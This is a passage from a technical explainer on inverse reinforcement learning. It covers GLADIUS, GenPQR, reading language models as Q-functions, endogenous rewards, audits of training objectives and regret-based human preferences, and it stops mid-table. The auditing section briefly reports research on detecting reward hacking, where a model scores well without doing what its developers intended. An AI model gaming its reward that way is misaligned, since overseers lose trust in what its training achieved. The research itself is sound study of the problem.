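- *Anchor.* The second loss covers only the steps on which the agent took the anchor action, whose reward g(s) the analyst knows. It is the square of the Bellman error, g(s) + γE[V(s′)] − Q(s, anchor), and it determines the level of Q in each state.

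Neither loss contains an unknown reward, so GLADIUS can search over Q directly, as IQ-Learn does. The true Q-function minimises both losses, so with unlimited data no compromise between them is needed, and any Q that minimises their sum must minimise each one. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain use this to prove that the combined loss identifies Q, and therefore the reward, in every state the agent visits.

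### The bias from a single next state

The Bellman error contains an average over next states, but the record shows only one next state for each step. Suppose we use that one state in place of the average. The sampled error is then

X = g(s) + γV(s′) − Q(s, anchor)

The average of X is the Bellman error, so a single next state causes no bias at this point. Squaring X does. The average square of any random quantity is the square of its average plus its variance, and V(s′) is the only random part of X, so

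E[X²] = (Bellman error)² + γ² Var[V(s′)]

For example, suppose an anchor action with zero reward leads equally often to a state with value 10 and a state with value 12, and γ = 0.9. The correct action value is 0.9 × 11 = 9.9. The sampled errors are −0.9 and +0.9, so the average squared error is 0.81, although the Bellman error is zero.

More data will not remove the extra 0.81. As with IQ-Learn's penalty, training can lower it by bringing the network's values for the two next states closer together. If those values were 10.5 and 11.5, the extra term would fall to 0.20.

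Two independent next states for the same state and action would solve the problem, because the product of their two sampled errors has the right average. Recorded data rarely contain such pairs. GLADIUS instead trains a second network, ζ(s,a), to predict V(s′) from the current state and action. The best possible prediction is the average of V(s′), and its mean squared error is the variance. The corrected anchor loss is therefore

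[g(s) + γV(s′) − Q(s, anchor)]² − γ²[V(s′) − ζ(s, anchor)]²

In the example, ζ should be 11. The second term is then 0.81 × 1, and the corrected loss is zero, as it should be. If ζ is wrong by e, the corrected loss is too small by γ²e² on average. Improving ζ therefore raises this loss while improving Q lowers it, and the algorithm alternates between the two:

1. Take a batch of recorded steps, including steps with other actions, and adjust ζ to predict V(s′) more accurately.
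2. Take another batch and adjust Q to reduce the choice loss plus the corrected anchor loss.
3. After many rounds, compute the reward as r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γζ(s,a).

The last step doesn't require estimating the transition probabilities, because ζ already estimates the average next value for every action. Kang notes that when transitions are deterministic, the variance is zero, so Q can be trained without ζ.

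### What the guarantee requires

After T rounds of training on N recorded steps, the typical error in Q is at best of order N^(−1/2) + T^(−1/4). Halving the first term takes four times as much data, and halving the second takes 16 times as many rounds.

A neural network's loss can have flat spots where training stops too early. The proof rules these out with the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the squared slope of the loss to be at least a fixed multiple of its height above the minimum, so the slope can be zero only at the minimum. The sum of two losses that each satisfy this condition may not satisfy it. According to Kang, the sum does satisfy it here because the choice loss controls the gaps between actions and the anchor loss controls the level.

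The result assumes that the network can represent the true Q-function exactly, that the training steps shrink at a suitable rate, and that a small excess loss implies a small error in Q. It also assumes that small changes to the network's parameters can adjust its output independently at every state and action in the data. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain show that very wide networks can meet this condition, but the condition requires at least as many parameters as there are distinct pairs of states and actions. In their largest experiment, a network with roughly 1,150 parameters learned from about 80,000 different states, so the guarantee does not cover that experiment.

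The theorem also bounds only the error in Q. The error in the estimated reward includes the error in ζ as well, which can be large for actions the agent rarely takes.

### Reward errors on the simulated buses

In the simulation, a bus's mileage runs from 1 to 20. Keeping the engine costs 1 per unit of mileage and adds 1, 2, 3 or 4 units with equal probability. Replacing it costs 5 and resets the mileage to 1. The discount factor is 0.95, and each trajectory follows one bus for 100 periods.

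Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain trained each method on 80 per cent of the trajectories. They measured the average percentage error in the estimated reward over the steps the agent actually took, so common situations count most. On this measure, guessing zero for every reward gives an error of exactly 100 per cent.

Rust's nested fixed-point method and ML-IRL, a likelihood method that Siliang Zeng and colleagues published in 2023, were given the true transition probabilities and the fact that running costs rise linearly. SAmQ, also from 2023, was given neither. It clusters similar states and then applies the Bellman equation repeatedly to the clusters.

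| Trajectories | GLADIUS | SAmQ | Rust's method | ML-IRL | Cloning | IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.44% | 4.92% | 3.62% | 3.62% | 81% | 114% |
| 250 | 0.84% | 3.65% | 1.37% | 1.10% | 72% | 113% |
| 1,000 | 0.52% | 1.55% | 0.71% | 0.64% | 72% | 113% |
| 5,000 | 0.12% | — | 0.40% | 0.43% | 46% | 119% |

IQ-Learn did worse than a guess of zero at every sample size. SAmQ's program ran out of memory with 2,500 or more trajectories. With 100 times as much data, the error of Rust's method fell by a factor of nine, close to the factor of ten expected from an N^(−1/2) rate. GLADIUS's error fell by a factor of 29.

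Two things may explain why GLADIUS matched methods that knew the transition probabilities and the shape of the cost curve. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain point out that more than 90 per cent of the steps occur at mileages of 5 or less, where GLADIUS is slightly more accurate. GLADIUS also seems to have been given the replacement cost, which Rust's method and ML-IRL had to estimate. Kang gives replacement as the anchor action in the bus problem, and GLADIUS's estimates of the replacement reward are within 0.3 per cent of −5 at every mileage.

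Replacements make up more than 40 per cent of the test steps, so this advantage affects the overall error. In the detailed results for 50 trajectories, GLADIUS and Rust's method have almost the same overall error, 3.5 and 3.6 per cent. On the steps where the manager kept the engine, GLADIUS's error is 6.2 per cent, compared with 3.5 per cent for Rust's method. With 1,000 trajectories, GLADIUS is more accurate on these steps too, by 0.5 to 1.2 per cent, although Rust's method still had an extra cost to estimate.

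The basic benchmark also doesn't test the correction for single-sample bias. Replacement always returns the mileage to 1, so the anchor's next state isn't random and the variance term is zero. The second network is useful here only for computing the rewards for keeping the engine.

### Errors in Q and in the reward at each mileage

The detailed results include GLADIUS's estimates of both Q and the reward, so we can compare the two errors. The table covers the decision to keep the engine.

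| Trajectories | Mileage | Times kept in test data | Error in Q | Error in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 412 | 0.53 (1.0%) | 0.07 (7.4%) |
| 50 | 5 | 8 | 0.36 (0.6%) | 0.12 (2.4%) |
| 50 | 10 | 0 | 4.15 (6.7%) | 3.68 (37%) |
| 1,000 | 1 | 7,994 | 0.10 (0.2%) | 0.00 (0.0%) |
| 1,000 | 5 | 274 | 0.13 (0.2%) | 0.03 (0.7%) |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 0.75 (1.2%) | 0.64 (6.4%) |

The absolute error in the reward is smaller than the absolute error in Q in every row. The percentage error is larger for the reward in every row but one, because the true Q-values lie between −52 and −63 while the rewards lie between −1 and −10.

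With 50 trajectories, GLADIUS's action values are too low by roughly half a unit at all the common, low mileages, so subtracting the discounted next value cancels most of this error. At mileage 10, little of the error cancels, because a manager who keeps such an old engine will almost certainly replace it in the next period. The next state's value therefore depends on the value of replacing, which GLADIUS estimates well, and nearly all of the 4.15 error in Q passes into the reward.

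With the same 50 trajectories, Rust's method has an error of only 3.5 per cent at mileage 10. It correctly assumes that cost is linear in mileage, so it can extrapolate from low mileages to high ones.

### Adding variables that do not matter

In a harder version, each bus also has up to 100 extra variables, which the simulation redraws every period from the whole numbers between −10 and 10. They affect neither the reward nor the mileage, but the methods' inputs don't indicate this. With 100 of them, there are more than 10¹³⁰ possible states, far too many for Rust's method to list. Every method learned from 1,000 trajectories.

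| Extra variables | GLADIUS | SAmQ | Cloning | IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.24% | 1.79% | 151% | 112% |
| 5 | 2.51% | 2.77% | 171% | 192% |
| 20 | 6.07% | — | 180% | 180% |
| 100 | 11.35% | — | 289% | 321% |

GLADIUS's error grows slowly, while cloning and IQ-Learn end up about three times as far from the truth as a guess of zero. Much of their deterioration may come from the missing level of Q, which the choice loss allows to depend on the extra variables. Those variables change completely from one period to the next, so the errors in the current and next levels would be largely unrelated and would not cancel in the reward.

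### Missing anchor or estimation error

The published description of this experiment gives the loss that cloning and IQ-Learn each minimise, but not the formula used to convert their outputs into rewards. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain attribute the large errors to neither method ensuring that the Bellman equation holds. But IQ-Learn's Q-function always satisfies the Bellman equation for IQ-Learn's own reward, so the lack of an anchor is a better explanation.

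A calculation shows how much damage a missing anchor can do. Suppose a cloning network learned the manager's choice probabilities exactly. We can then compute the average error for the same mix of test steps under different assumptions about the level of Q:

- If log π(a|s) serves as the reward, the error is 88 per cent. Keeping the engine at mileage 1 gets a reward of −0.10 instead of −1, and replacing it at mileage 5 gets −0.10 instead of −5.
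- If the two action values in each state add up to zero, and the analyst computes the reward from them with the correct γ and transition probabilities, the error is about 100 per cent.
- If the analyst knows that replacement costs 5, the error is zero.

Errors as large as the reported 72 and 113 per cent can therefore arise without any estimation error.

The comparison with GLADIUS suggests that estimation error contributed little to cloning's reward error. Cloning minimises the first of GLADIUS's two losses on the same data. With 1,000 trajectories, adding the second, the anchor loss, reduces the reward error from 72 per cent to 0.52 per cent. The recorded choices evidently contained enough information about the gaps between action values to recover the reward accurately once the anchor loss fixed the level of those values.

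IQ-Learn's results support the same conclusion, though less clearly, because its penalty also changes what it learns. Its error stays between 112 and 119 per cent as the data increase a hundredfold, whereas estimation error should shrink. Cloning's error falls from 81 to 46 per cent, but better estimates of the choices cannot explain this, since choices carry no information about the level of Q. Perhaps training on more data takes more steps and leaves the network at a different arbitrary level.

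### Why imitation is easier

Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain call imitation strictly easier than reward recovery because any Q-function that minimises both of GLADIUS's losses also minimises the choice loss, but a Q-function can minimise the choice loss without minimising both.

They therefore predicted that cloning would imitate better than GLADIUS, and tested this on Lunar Lander, Cartpole and Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-jointed arm. The demonstrations came from experts trained by reinforcement learning. The table gives each method's average score over 100 episodes as a percentage of the expert's. Lower percentages are better on Acrobot because its scores are negative.

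| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | IQ-Learn | GLADIUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 1 | 103.4 | 83.8 | 107.3 |
| Lunar Lander | 15 | 107.4 | 106.5 | 106.1 |
| Cartpole | 1 or 15 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Acrobot | 1 | 100.6 | 103.5 | 103.7 |
| Acrobot | 15 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 96.5 |

With 15 demonstrations, all three methods match or slightly beat the expert. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain overstate the results when they conclude that cloning consistently does best. GLADIUS was ahead on Lunar Lander with one and three demonstrations, all the methods had perfect scores on Cartpole, and most of the other differences are small compared with the variation between episodes. The logical argument doesn't depend on these scores, because a problem can have more solutions even if some methods for finding one don't score higher on limited data.

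The experiments measure imitation only on the control tasks and reward accuracy only on the buses. Another set of experiments measures both on the same task.

### Recovering the reward by classification and regression

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* separates imitation from reward recovery completely. Its method, GenPQR, replaces the anchor assumption with a more general one:

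Σ μ(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s), summing over all actions a

The analyst chooses weights μ(a|s) that add up to one in each state, and supplies the weighted average reward g(s). Putting all the weight on one action gives an ordinary anchor. GenPQR then works as follows, with α = 1:

1. *Classify.* Train any classifier that outputs probabilities to predict the agent's action from the state. The logarithm of its output estimates u(s,a) = log π(a|s).
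2. *Regress.* Find the function F that satisfies F(s,a) = u(s,a) − g(s) + γE[Σ μ(b|s′)F(s′,b)]. Start with F = 0, compute the right-hand side for every recorded step using the observed next state, fit a regression to the results, and repeat.
3. *Subtract.* Compute r(s,a) = F(s,a) − Σ μ(b|s)F(s,b) + g(s).

F is the action value for an imaginary agent that earns the reward u − g and picks its later actions with probabilities μ. Using single next states causes no bias in step 2 because the right-hand side is a fixed target during each regression, so the randomness in s′ is ordinary noise that the regression averages out.

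In the two-state example, the anchor is "stay", with true rewards of 0 in A and 1 in B. In A, the classifier gives u = −1.24 for staying and −0.34 for moving. At γ = 0.9, F is −12.4 for staying in A and −13.4 for staying in B. Moving from A leads to B, so its F is −0.34 − 0.9 × 13.4 = −12.4. The last step gives a reward of −12.4 + 12.4 + 0 = 0 for moving from A, which is correct.

The first step is behavioural cloning, and someone who only wants to imitate the agent can stop there. The other two steps need γ, the recorded next states and the outside information in μ and g.

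This information can come from several sources. The anchor action can differ between states, for example when it is the status quo in each one. In medicine, an analyst might learn the long-run value h(s) of standard care from records of past outcomes, which fixes the average reward at g(s) = h(s) − γE[h(s′)], where s′ is the next state under standard care. The weights can also be the agent's own choice probabilities, if a second dataset gives the average reward in each state. The analyst can switch between these assumptions without retraining the classifier.

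A wrong assumption still gives a wrong reward. If the analyst of the two-state agent assumed that the rewards for staying and moving average zero in each state, GenPQR would return −0.45 for staying in A, 0.45 for moving from A, 0.45 for staying in B and −0.45 for moving from B. These rewards reproduce the agent's choices perfectly, but the true rewards in B average 1.

### How accurate the classifier has to be

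GenPQR's error bound has separate terms for the regression and the classifier:

reward error ≤ √C₁ × [regression error + (1 + γ√C₂/(1 − γ)) × error in log π]

The errors are root mean squares over the recorded behaviour. C₁ is the largest ratio of μ(a|s) to π(a|s), so it is large when the analyst puts weight on actions that the agent rarely takes. C₂ also depends on how well the records cover the states that an agent following μ would reach. In the best case, both equal 1. The bound then multiplies the classifier's error by 10 at γ = 0.9 and by 100 at γ = 0.99, but leaves the regression error unchanged. A classifier accurate enough for imitation may therefore be too inaccurate for recovering the reward.

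With suitable function classes, both errors shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. The classifier's part also grows as the agent's least likely action becomes rarer.

The GenPQR experiments compare reward estimates in the synthetic environment from the PQR study, with five actions and 1,000 training trajectories of ten steps each. The log loss in the table is the average of −log π(a|s) on new data, so lower values mean better predictions of the agent's choices. The results are averages over 100 runs.

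| Source of the reward | Policy estimate | Log loss | Reward error (mean squared) | Correlation with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenPQR | Cloning | 1.546 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| GenPQR | AIRL | 1.608 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| PQR | AIRL | 1.608 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| AIRL's own state-only reward | AIRL | 1.608 | 2.17 | −0.01 |
| log π used as the reward | AIRL | 1.608 | 3.40 | 0.37 |

The four methods based on AIRL share one policy estimate, so they predict the agent's choices equally well, but their reward errors range from 0.63 to 3.40. Some of the 3.40 is probably a constant shift, because log π is never positive. Such a shift does not affect correlation, so it cannot explain why correlation rises from 0.37 to 0.72 when GenPQR adds the anchor and the regression.

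However, AIRL's policy estimate was inaccurate. Its log loss was almost the same as the 1.609 obtained by giving all five actions equal probability. Cloning's log loss was only 4 per cent lower than AIRL's, but using cloning instead of AIRL to estimate the policy reduced GenPQR's reward error by 41 per cent. Better imitation can therefore make the recovered reward much more accurate once an anchor fixes its level.

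The regression also affects the reward error. With cloning's policy estimate, the error rose from 0.37 to 1.07 when boosted decision trees replaced the neural network in the second step. The trees ran for only four rounds, compared with eight for the network. At γ = 0.9, up to 66 per cent of the initial error in F can remain after four rounds and up to 43 per cent after eight, although part of this cancels in the final subtraction.

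In the experiment with 20 actions and a second dataset of average rewards, a version of GenPQR given the exact choice probabilities and average rewards still had an error of 0.097. That is less than half of GenPQR's error with 5,000 extra trajectories, the largest dataset, so more than half of that error came from estimating these two inputs.

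## Language models read as Q-functions

Language models are trained by behavioural cloning on a very large scale, learning to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text people have written. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that we can also read such a model as a softmax agent whose scores for the next token are action values. Several researchers have since tried to compute a reward from those scores.

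### Text generation as a decision process

The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and an action is the choice of the next token. Transitions are deterministic, because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text. The episode ends when the model produces an end-of-text token. Researchers usually set γ to 1, so later tokens count as much as earlier ones.

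At each step, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and picks a token with probability proportional to exp(score/α). This is the softmax rule with the scores in place of Q. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that a language model is always the optimal softmax agent for some reward function. The result applies even to an untrained network with random scores, so it isn't evidence that a model has a sensible objective.

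As before, the choices determine Q only up to an additive constant for each state. The network's scores imply a particular constant, but next-token training depends only on the probabilities, which the constant doesn't affect, so the training text doesn't determine it.

### Why shaping cancels over a whole answer

With certain transitions and γ = 1, the Bellman equation is Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s′). Since α log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), each token satisfies

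α log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s)

If we add this up over all the tokens in an answer, every intermediate V appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. Only the values of the finished text and the prompt remain. If nothing follows the finished text, its value is zero, and

total reward = α log π(answer | prompt) + V(prompt)

V(prompt) is the same for every answer to that prompt, so the difference in total reward between two answers is α times the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. An observer can compute this difference without an anchor action. Totals for different prompts cannot be compared, because each prompt has its own unknown constant.

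The rewards of single tokens remain ambiguous. Suppose a model with α = 1 can answer "What is 12 × 12?" with "It's 144", "It's 124" or "Unsure", and each word or number is one token:

| Token | True reward | Shaped reward | Log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's" | 0 | 1 | −0.24 |
| "144", after "It's" | 1 | 0 | −0.31 |
| "124", after "It's" | 0 | −1 | −1.31 |
| "Unsure" | 0 | 0 | −1.55 |

Under both rewards, the model starts with "It's" 79 per cent of the time, and after "It's" it chooses "144" 73 per cent of the time. The true reward gives the correct answer 0 for "It's" and 1 for "144", while the shaped reward gives it 1 for "It's" and 0 for "144". The correct answer therefore totals 1 under both rewards, and the other two answers total 0. The log probabilities add up to −0.55 for the correct answer and −1.55 for each of the others, so adding the prompt's value of 1.55 gives the true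 totals of 1 and 0. But we cannot tell from these choices whether the model earned its reward for "It's" or for "144".

*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes a common way of training models to reason, in which a program marks the finished answer right or wrong and earlier tokens receive no reward. An observer who assumes a model was trained this way can assign the total reward to the last token, which leaves only the constant for each prompt unknown.

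The totals also depend on the finished text having a value of zero. A model would choose its words in exactly the same way if it earned nothing for any token but ending with "It's 144" led to something worth 1 later. This matters in conversations, where the user usually replies.

### The reference model

Developers often train language models further with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then learns to produce answers with a high reward. A penalty of strength β discourages the language model from moving far from a reference model, usually the same model before this stage.

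The penalty makes the trained model a softmax agent with temperature β and reward r + β log π_ref, where π_ref is the reference model's policy. For each token,

β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s)

An observer who wants r therefore needs both the trained model and the reference model. Suppose the reference model assigns one answer ten times the probability of another, the trained model assigns them equal probability, and β is 0.1. The second answer's reward must be higher by 0.1 × log 10 ≈ 0.23. An observer with only the trained model would conclude that the two answers had the same reward.

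Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this equation to train a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. It adds up the left-hand side over each answer and adjusts the model until the totals predict which answer people preferred. V(prompt) cancels because both answers have the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this rules out no pattern of preferences, since every reward is equivalent, up to shaping, to one of the form β log(π/π_ref).

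They also looked at the rewards that DPO implies for single tokens, using a model with 2.8 billion parameters trained to summarise Reddit posts. One post was about a job offer of $38,000. When they changed its summary to an offer of $250,000 for a management position, the token rewards changed mainly at those two errors. This is a single example, and they did not measure an error rate. It also does not show which tokens earned the reward, because the left-hand side of the equation is an advantage. An advantage falls as soon as a mistake makes a good outcome less likely, even if all the reward comes at the end.

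Later work found these token rewards less reliable. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which DPO did not assign credit precisely to the important tokens. *Se-DPO* (2026) tracked token rewards during training. The overall ranking of tokens by reward moved closer to the final ranking, but the top 20% of tokens still overlapped only partly with the final top 20%.

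### Rewards computed from next-token predictors

*Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extracts a reward from a language model without a reference model or further training. It treats the model's token scores as Q-values and applies the formula from IQ-Learn, subtracting the next state's value from each token's score. The paper calls the result the endogenous reward.

Even someone who knew the demonstrator's policy perfectly could not recover the true reward, so the paper analyses comparisons between answers instead. If the demonstrator is a softmax agent, the predicted probability that one answer beats another is wrong by at most αHε/2, where H is the number of tokens and ε is the largest error in the log probability of any token. The bound is weak for long answers. With α = 1, 500 tokens and an error of 0.01, it is 2.5, but two probabilities can never differ by more than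 1.

Li, Xu and colleagues tested the reward on RM-Bench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is labelled as better. The table shows the percentage of pairs for which each method picked that answer. The trained model is Skywork's, the best of the four in the comparison. The generative verifier prompts a language model to judge whether an answer is correct and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score.

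| Method | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 70.2 |
| Trained reward model | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 70.1 |
| Generative verifier | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 64.6 |

The endogenous reward matches the trained model on average only because it does much better on chat. (The published figures are slightly inconsistent, since its four category scores average 71.5, not the reported 70.2.) The reward came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model already tuned to follow instructions, so some of its accuracy may be due to that tuning.

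The endogenous reward was evaluated against the benchmark's labels. This tests whether the reward is useful for judging answers, but not whether it is the reward of the people who wrote the training text. The reward also changes with the instructions in the prompt. On a set of academic questions, it agreed with the preferred answers 77 per cent of the time when the prompt described an academic, and 32 per cent when the prompt described a specialist in literature and art.

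Li, Xu and colleagues then used the endogenous reward to train a mathematics model, whose average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. The formula for the total reward implies that the answer with the highest endogenous reward is the one the original model was most likely to give. Training therefore makes answers that were already likely even more likely, which may explain the higher score. Li, Xu and colleagues point out that repeating the process with the improved model would achieve nothing more, and warn that the method could amplify the original model's biases.

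Using probability as a reward also favours short answers. Suppose half of all people answer a question with "Yes" and the other half give a full explanation, in one of 1,000 equally common wordings. Each explanation is then 1,000 times less likely than "Yes", so at α = 1 its total reward is lower by 6.9. Few people would conclude that the writers thought the explanations were worse.

In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) corrected the reward for length by subtracting the log probability under a half-trained copy of the same model. They fine-tuned four language models on 100,000 demonstrations, then trained each one further on the corrected reward. On three benchmarks judged by GPT-4o, the new models' answers beat those of the fine-tuned models 55 to 67 per cent of the time. Without the correction, this fell to 40 to 51 per cent, so the extra training mostly made the models worse.

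Subtracting the half-trained model's log probability changes the total reward of each answer, so it is not potential shaping. The corrected reward measures what the model learned in the second half of its training, which may be useful even if it is not what the demonstrators valued.

Li, Vu and colleagues also tried adding the state values back to the log probabilities, as the formula for the endogenous reward does. This is potential shaping, so in theory it should leave the best behaviour unchanged, but the win rates fell by 2 to 9 percentage points. They attribute this to noise in the state values, which is plausible because the training text does not determine the level of those values.

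*LC-ERD* (2026) describes the same ambiguity and removes it by choosing the reward with the smallest norm, a measure of overall size. Like IQ-Learn's penalty, this makes the answer unique by convention. The link to a true reward also requires good demonstrations. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists near-optimal training data among the assumptions behind the endogenous reward, and ordinary web text hardly meets that assumption.

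Rewards that a model learns from comparisons have the same reliability problem. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* compares rewards computed from a model's token probabilities with rewards from a separate output layer on the same model. The first kind tends to generalise worse, even with the same training data, because it relies more on superficial features of the tokens.

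### Auditing a model's training objective

An auditor might want to use the text a model produces to infer what its developers trained it to do. Researchers can test whether this works by training a model on a known reward, then trying to recover that reward from its text.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, did so with two small models of 70 million and 410 million parameters. The true reward came from a toxicity classifier and was higher for less toxic text. They trained each model on this reward and paired its answers with those of the original model. They then fitted a reward as a weighted sum of the original model's internal features, choosing the weights so that the trained model's answers scored higher than the original's.

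A simple demonstration used the smaller model and 500 sentences of the form "The [entity] is [adjective]", half of them toxic. The recovered reward identified acceptable sentences with a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.90, but its ranking correlated only 0.40 with the true one (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings). The demonstration was also easier than a real audit, because Joselowitz and colleagues used their knowledge of the objective to choose non-toxic outputs from the trained model and toxic outputs from the original.

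In the main experiment, the recovered rewards classified toxic text with 84 per cent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger one. Both were slightly more accurate than the classifier that supplied the true reward. A perfect copy of that classifier would have made the same mistakes, so the recovered rewards were good toxicity detectors but not the same function as the true reward.

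Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, estimate a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single one. They treat a whole answer as one action, so nothing follows it and Q equals the reward. This avoids the ambiguity between tokens, but it can't show which parts of an answer earned the reward. They tested the method with a toxicity classifier as the true reward, and again with a reward model for helpfulness:

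| True reward | Model size | Trained model's answer ranked higher | Separation of good and bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity classifier | 1 billion | 75.2% | 0.83 |
| Toxicity classifier | 8 billion | 77.3% | 0.92 |
| Helpfulness model | 1 billion | 72.5% | 0.70 |
| Helpfulness model | 8 billion | 72.9% | 0.70 |

The third column shows how often the recovered reward ranked the trained model's answer above the original model's. The last column gives the chance that it ranked a random good answer above a random bad one, where guessing would give 0.5.

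Bou and colleagues added the data in five rounds and used each round's distribution as the starting point for the next. The distribution narrowed considerably, which they interpret as the reward becoming less ambiguous, but accuracy was almost the same as with a single round (75 and 76 per cent). Exact Bayesian updating gives the same distribution whether the data arrive all at once or in parts, so the difference in width must come from the amount of data or from the approximation. A narrow distribution also shows only that few weighted sums of the chosen features fit the data, and the true reward may not be such a sum.

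The most informative test was to train the original model on the recovered reward. With the first-round reward, the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the rewards from later rounds, it wrote coherent text, and toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward. A reward can therefore rank existing answers fairly well and still fail when a model learns to maximise it.

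The distribution also helped identify answers to altered prompts. When Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts, the uncertainty in the reward was higher for an affected answer than for an unaffected one 86 to 88 per cent of the time. A toxicity score distinguished the two little better than chance.

These auditors looked for one known objective in fairly small models and had the original model for comparison. The more recent *IR³* (2026) has a broader aim. It applies inverse reinforcement learning to detecting and reducing reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers intended.

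### When people judge by regret

The reward that developers fit to human comparisons may itself be an advantage. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue that people comparing short clips of an agent's behaviour are more likely to judge by regret, which measures how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best ones. The usual assumption is that people prefer the clip with more total reward.

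Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Most people would prefer the first clip, which has a regret of 0, to the second, which has a regret of 4, even though both have a total reward of −2.

The argument that the fitted reward is then an advantage has three steps. Here V is the value of a state to an agent that always takes the best action.

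1. *Regret.* Taking action a in state s costs the agent V(s) − Q(s,a), which is minus the advantage. The regret of a clip is the sum of these costs.
2. *Preferences.* The probability that someone prefers the first clip is a logistic function of the second clip's regret minus the first's. This is the same as the first clip's total advantage minus the second's.
3. *Fitting.* The standard method looks for a function g whose totals over the two clips predict the preferences through the same logistic formula. If people judge by regret, the advantage fits. A researcher who assumes that people add up rewards will call it a reward.

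Using the exact advantage as a reward is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. The best action in each state has an advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative advantage, so no plan can earn more than 0. An agent that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward therefore behaves optimally, whatever the value of γ. Knox and colleagues also found that agents learned faster from the advantage than from the true reward, because the advantage immediately identifies the best action.

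The mistake matters when the environment changes, as it did when someone swapped the controls in the two-state example. Estimation errors can also cause problems in the original environment. If all the clips are the same length, adding a constant to g changes none of the predicted preferences, so the data don't determine that constant. But the constant can determine whether an agent tries to end the episode. If the agent can repeat a loop with a positive total, it will never finish. If every loop has a negative total, it will try to finish as soon as possible, even when the true reward favours continuing.

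Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small grid worlds with simulated preferences based on regret. They compared an agent that correctly used the estimated advantage, always taking the action where it was highest, with an agent that treated it as a reward and planned ahead. The two performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of these, the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which agent would do better. When Knox and colleagues shifted the estimates so that the best action in every state had an advantage of 0, the differences disappeared.

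They recommend the less drastic remedy of including clips that continue after the episode ends, with a reward of 0 for each extra step. This moved the highest value in each state closer to 0 but did not fully remove the problem.

When a language model gives a single answer to a prompt, judging by regret and judging by total reward lead to the same preferences. The two answers being compared start from the same prompt, transitions are deterministic and nothing follows the end of the text, so the difference in regret equals the difference in total reward. In a conversation, each reply is an action and the user's response affects the next state, so a rater who judges by regret also considers where the conversation is likely to go.

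Developers of systems such as ChatGPT fitted a reward function to comparisons between single replies, then trained the model as if each reply were the last, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0. Knox and colleagues point out that setting γ to 0 needs no special justification if the fitted function is an advantage function, because the reply with the highest advantage is the best for the whole conversation.

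Using the function as a reward in a different setting would still be risky. Suppose raters prefer a reply that asks a clarifying question because users usually respond and then get a better answer. The question gets a high score even if it has no value in itself. If a developer used that score to train a system for users who never respond, the system could learn to keep asking questions without ever giving an answer.

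## Human demonstrators whose way of choosing is unknown

The methods so far all assume a known rule for how the demonstrator's values lead to choices. The demonstrator takes the best action, follows the softmax rule or judges by regret, and the observer uses that rule to infer the values from the choices. But people misjudge risks and give in to temptation, and nobody has a complete description of how they choose. Without a known rule, choices don't determine even the gaps between action values.

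### One commuter and four explanations

A commuter can drive to work by a side road, which always takes 30 minutes, or by the motorway, which takes 20 minutes when clear and 60 when jammed. Jams occur on 10 per cent of days, so the motorway averages 24 minutes. The commuter cares only about time but wrongly believes jams occur on half of all days, which would make the average 40. With α = 10 minutes, the softmax rule gives the side road a probability of 73 per cent.

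An observer who assumes that the commuter knows the real traffic statistics sees someone who usually picks the slower road. The choices imply that the side road is better by 10 minutes, but it is actually 6 minutes slower on average. The observer concludes that the commuter dislikes motorways enough to spend 16 minutes avoiding them.

The same thing happens in any environment. Suppose the observer has the agent's exact action values but uses the actual transition probabilities where the agent used believed ones. The Bellman equation then gives

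inferred reward = r(s,a) + γ(E_believed[V(s′)] − E_actual[V(s′)])

For the motorway, with γ = 1, the term in brackets is −40 + 24 = −16, so the false belief has become part of the reward.

Other explanations fit the same choices. The commuter might know the true frequency of jams but count each minute of delay in a jam five times. Or they might have the false belief, want the longest possible journey and tend to pick the wrong road for that aim. The table shows how often each commuter would take the side road.

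| Explanation | Now | A sign shows the motorway is clear | Commuter learns how rare jams are |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief about jams | 73% | 27% | 35% |
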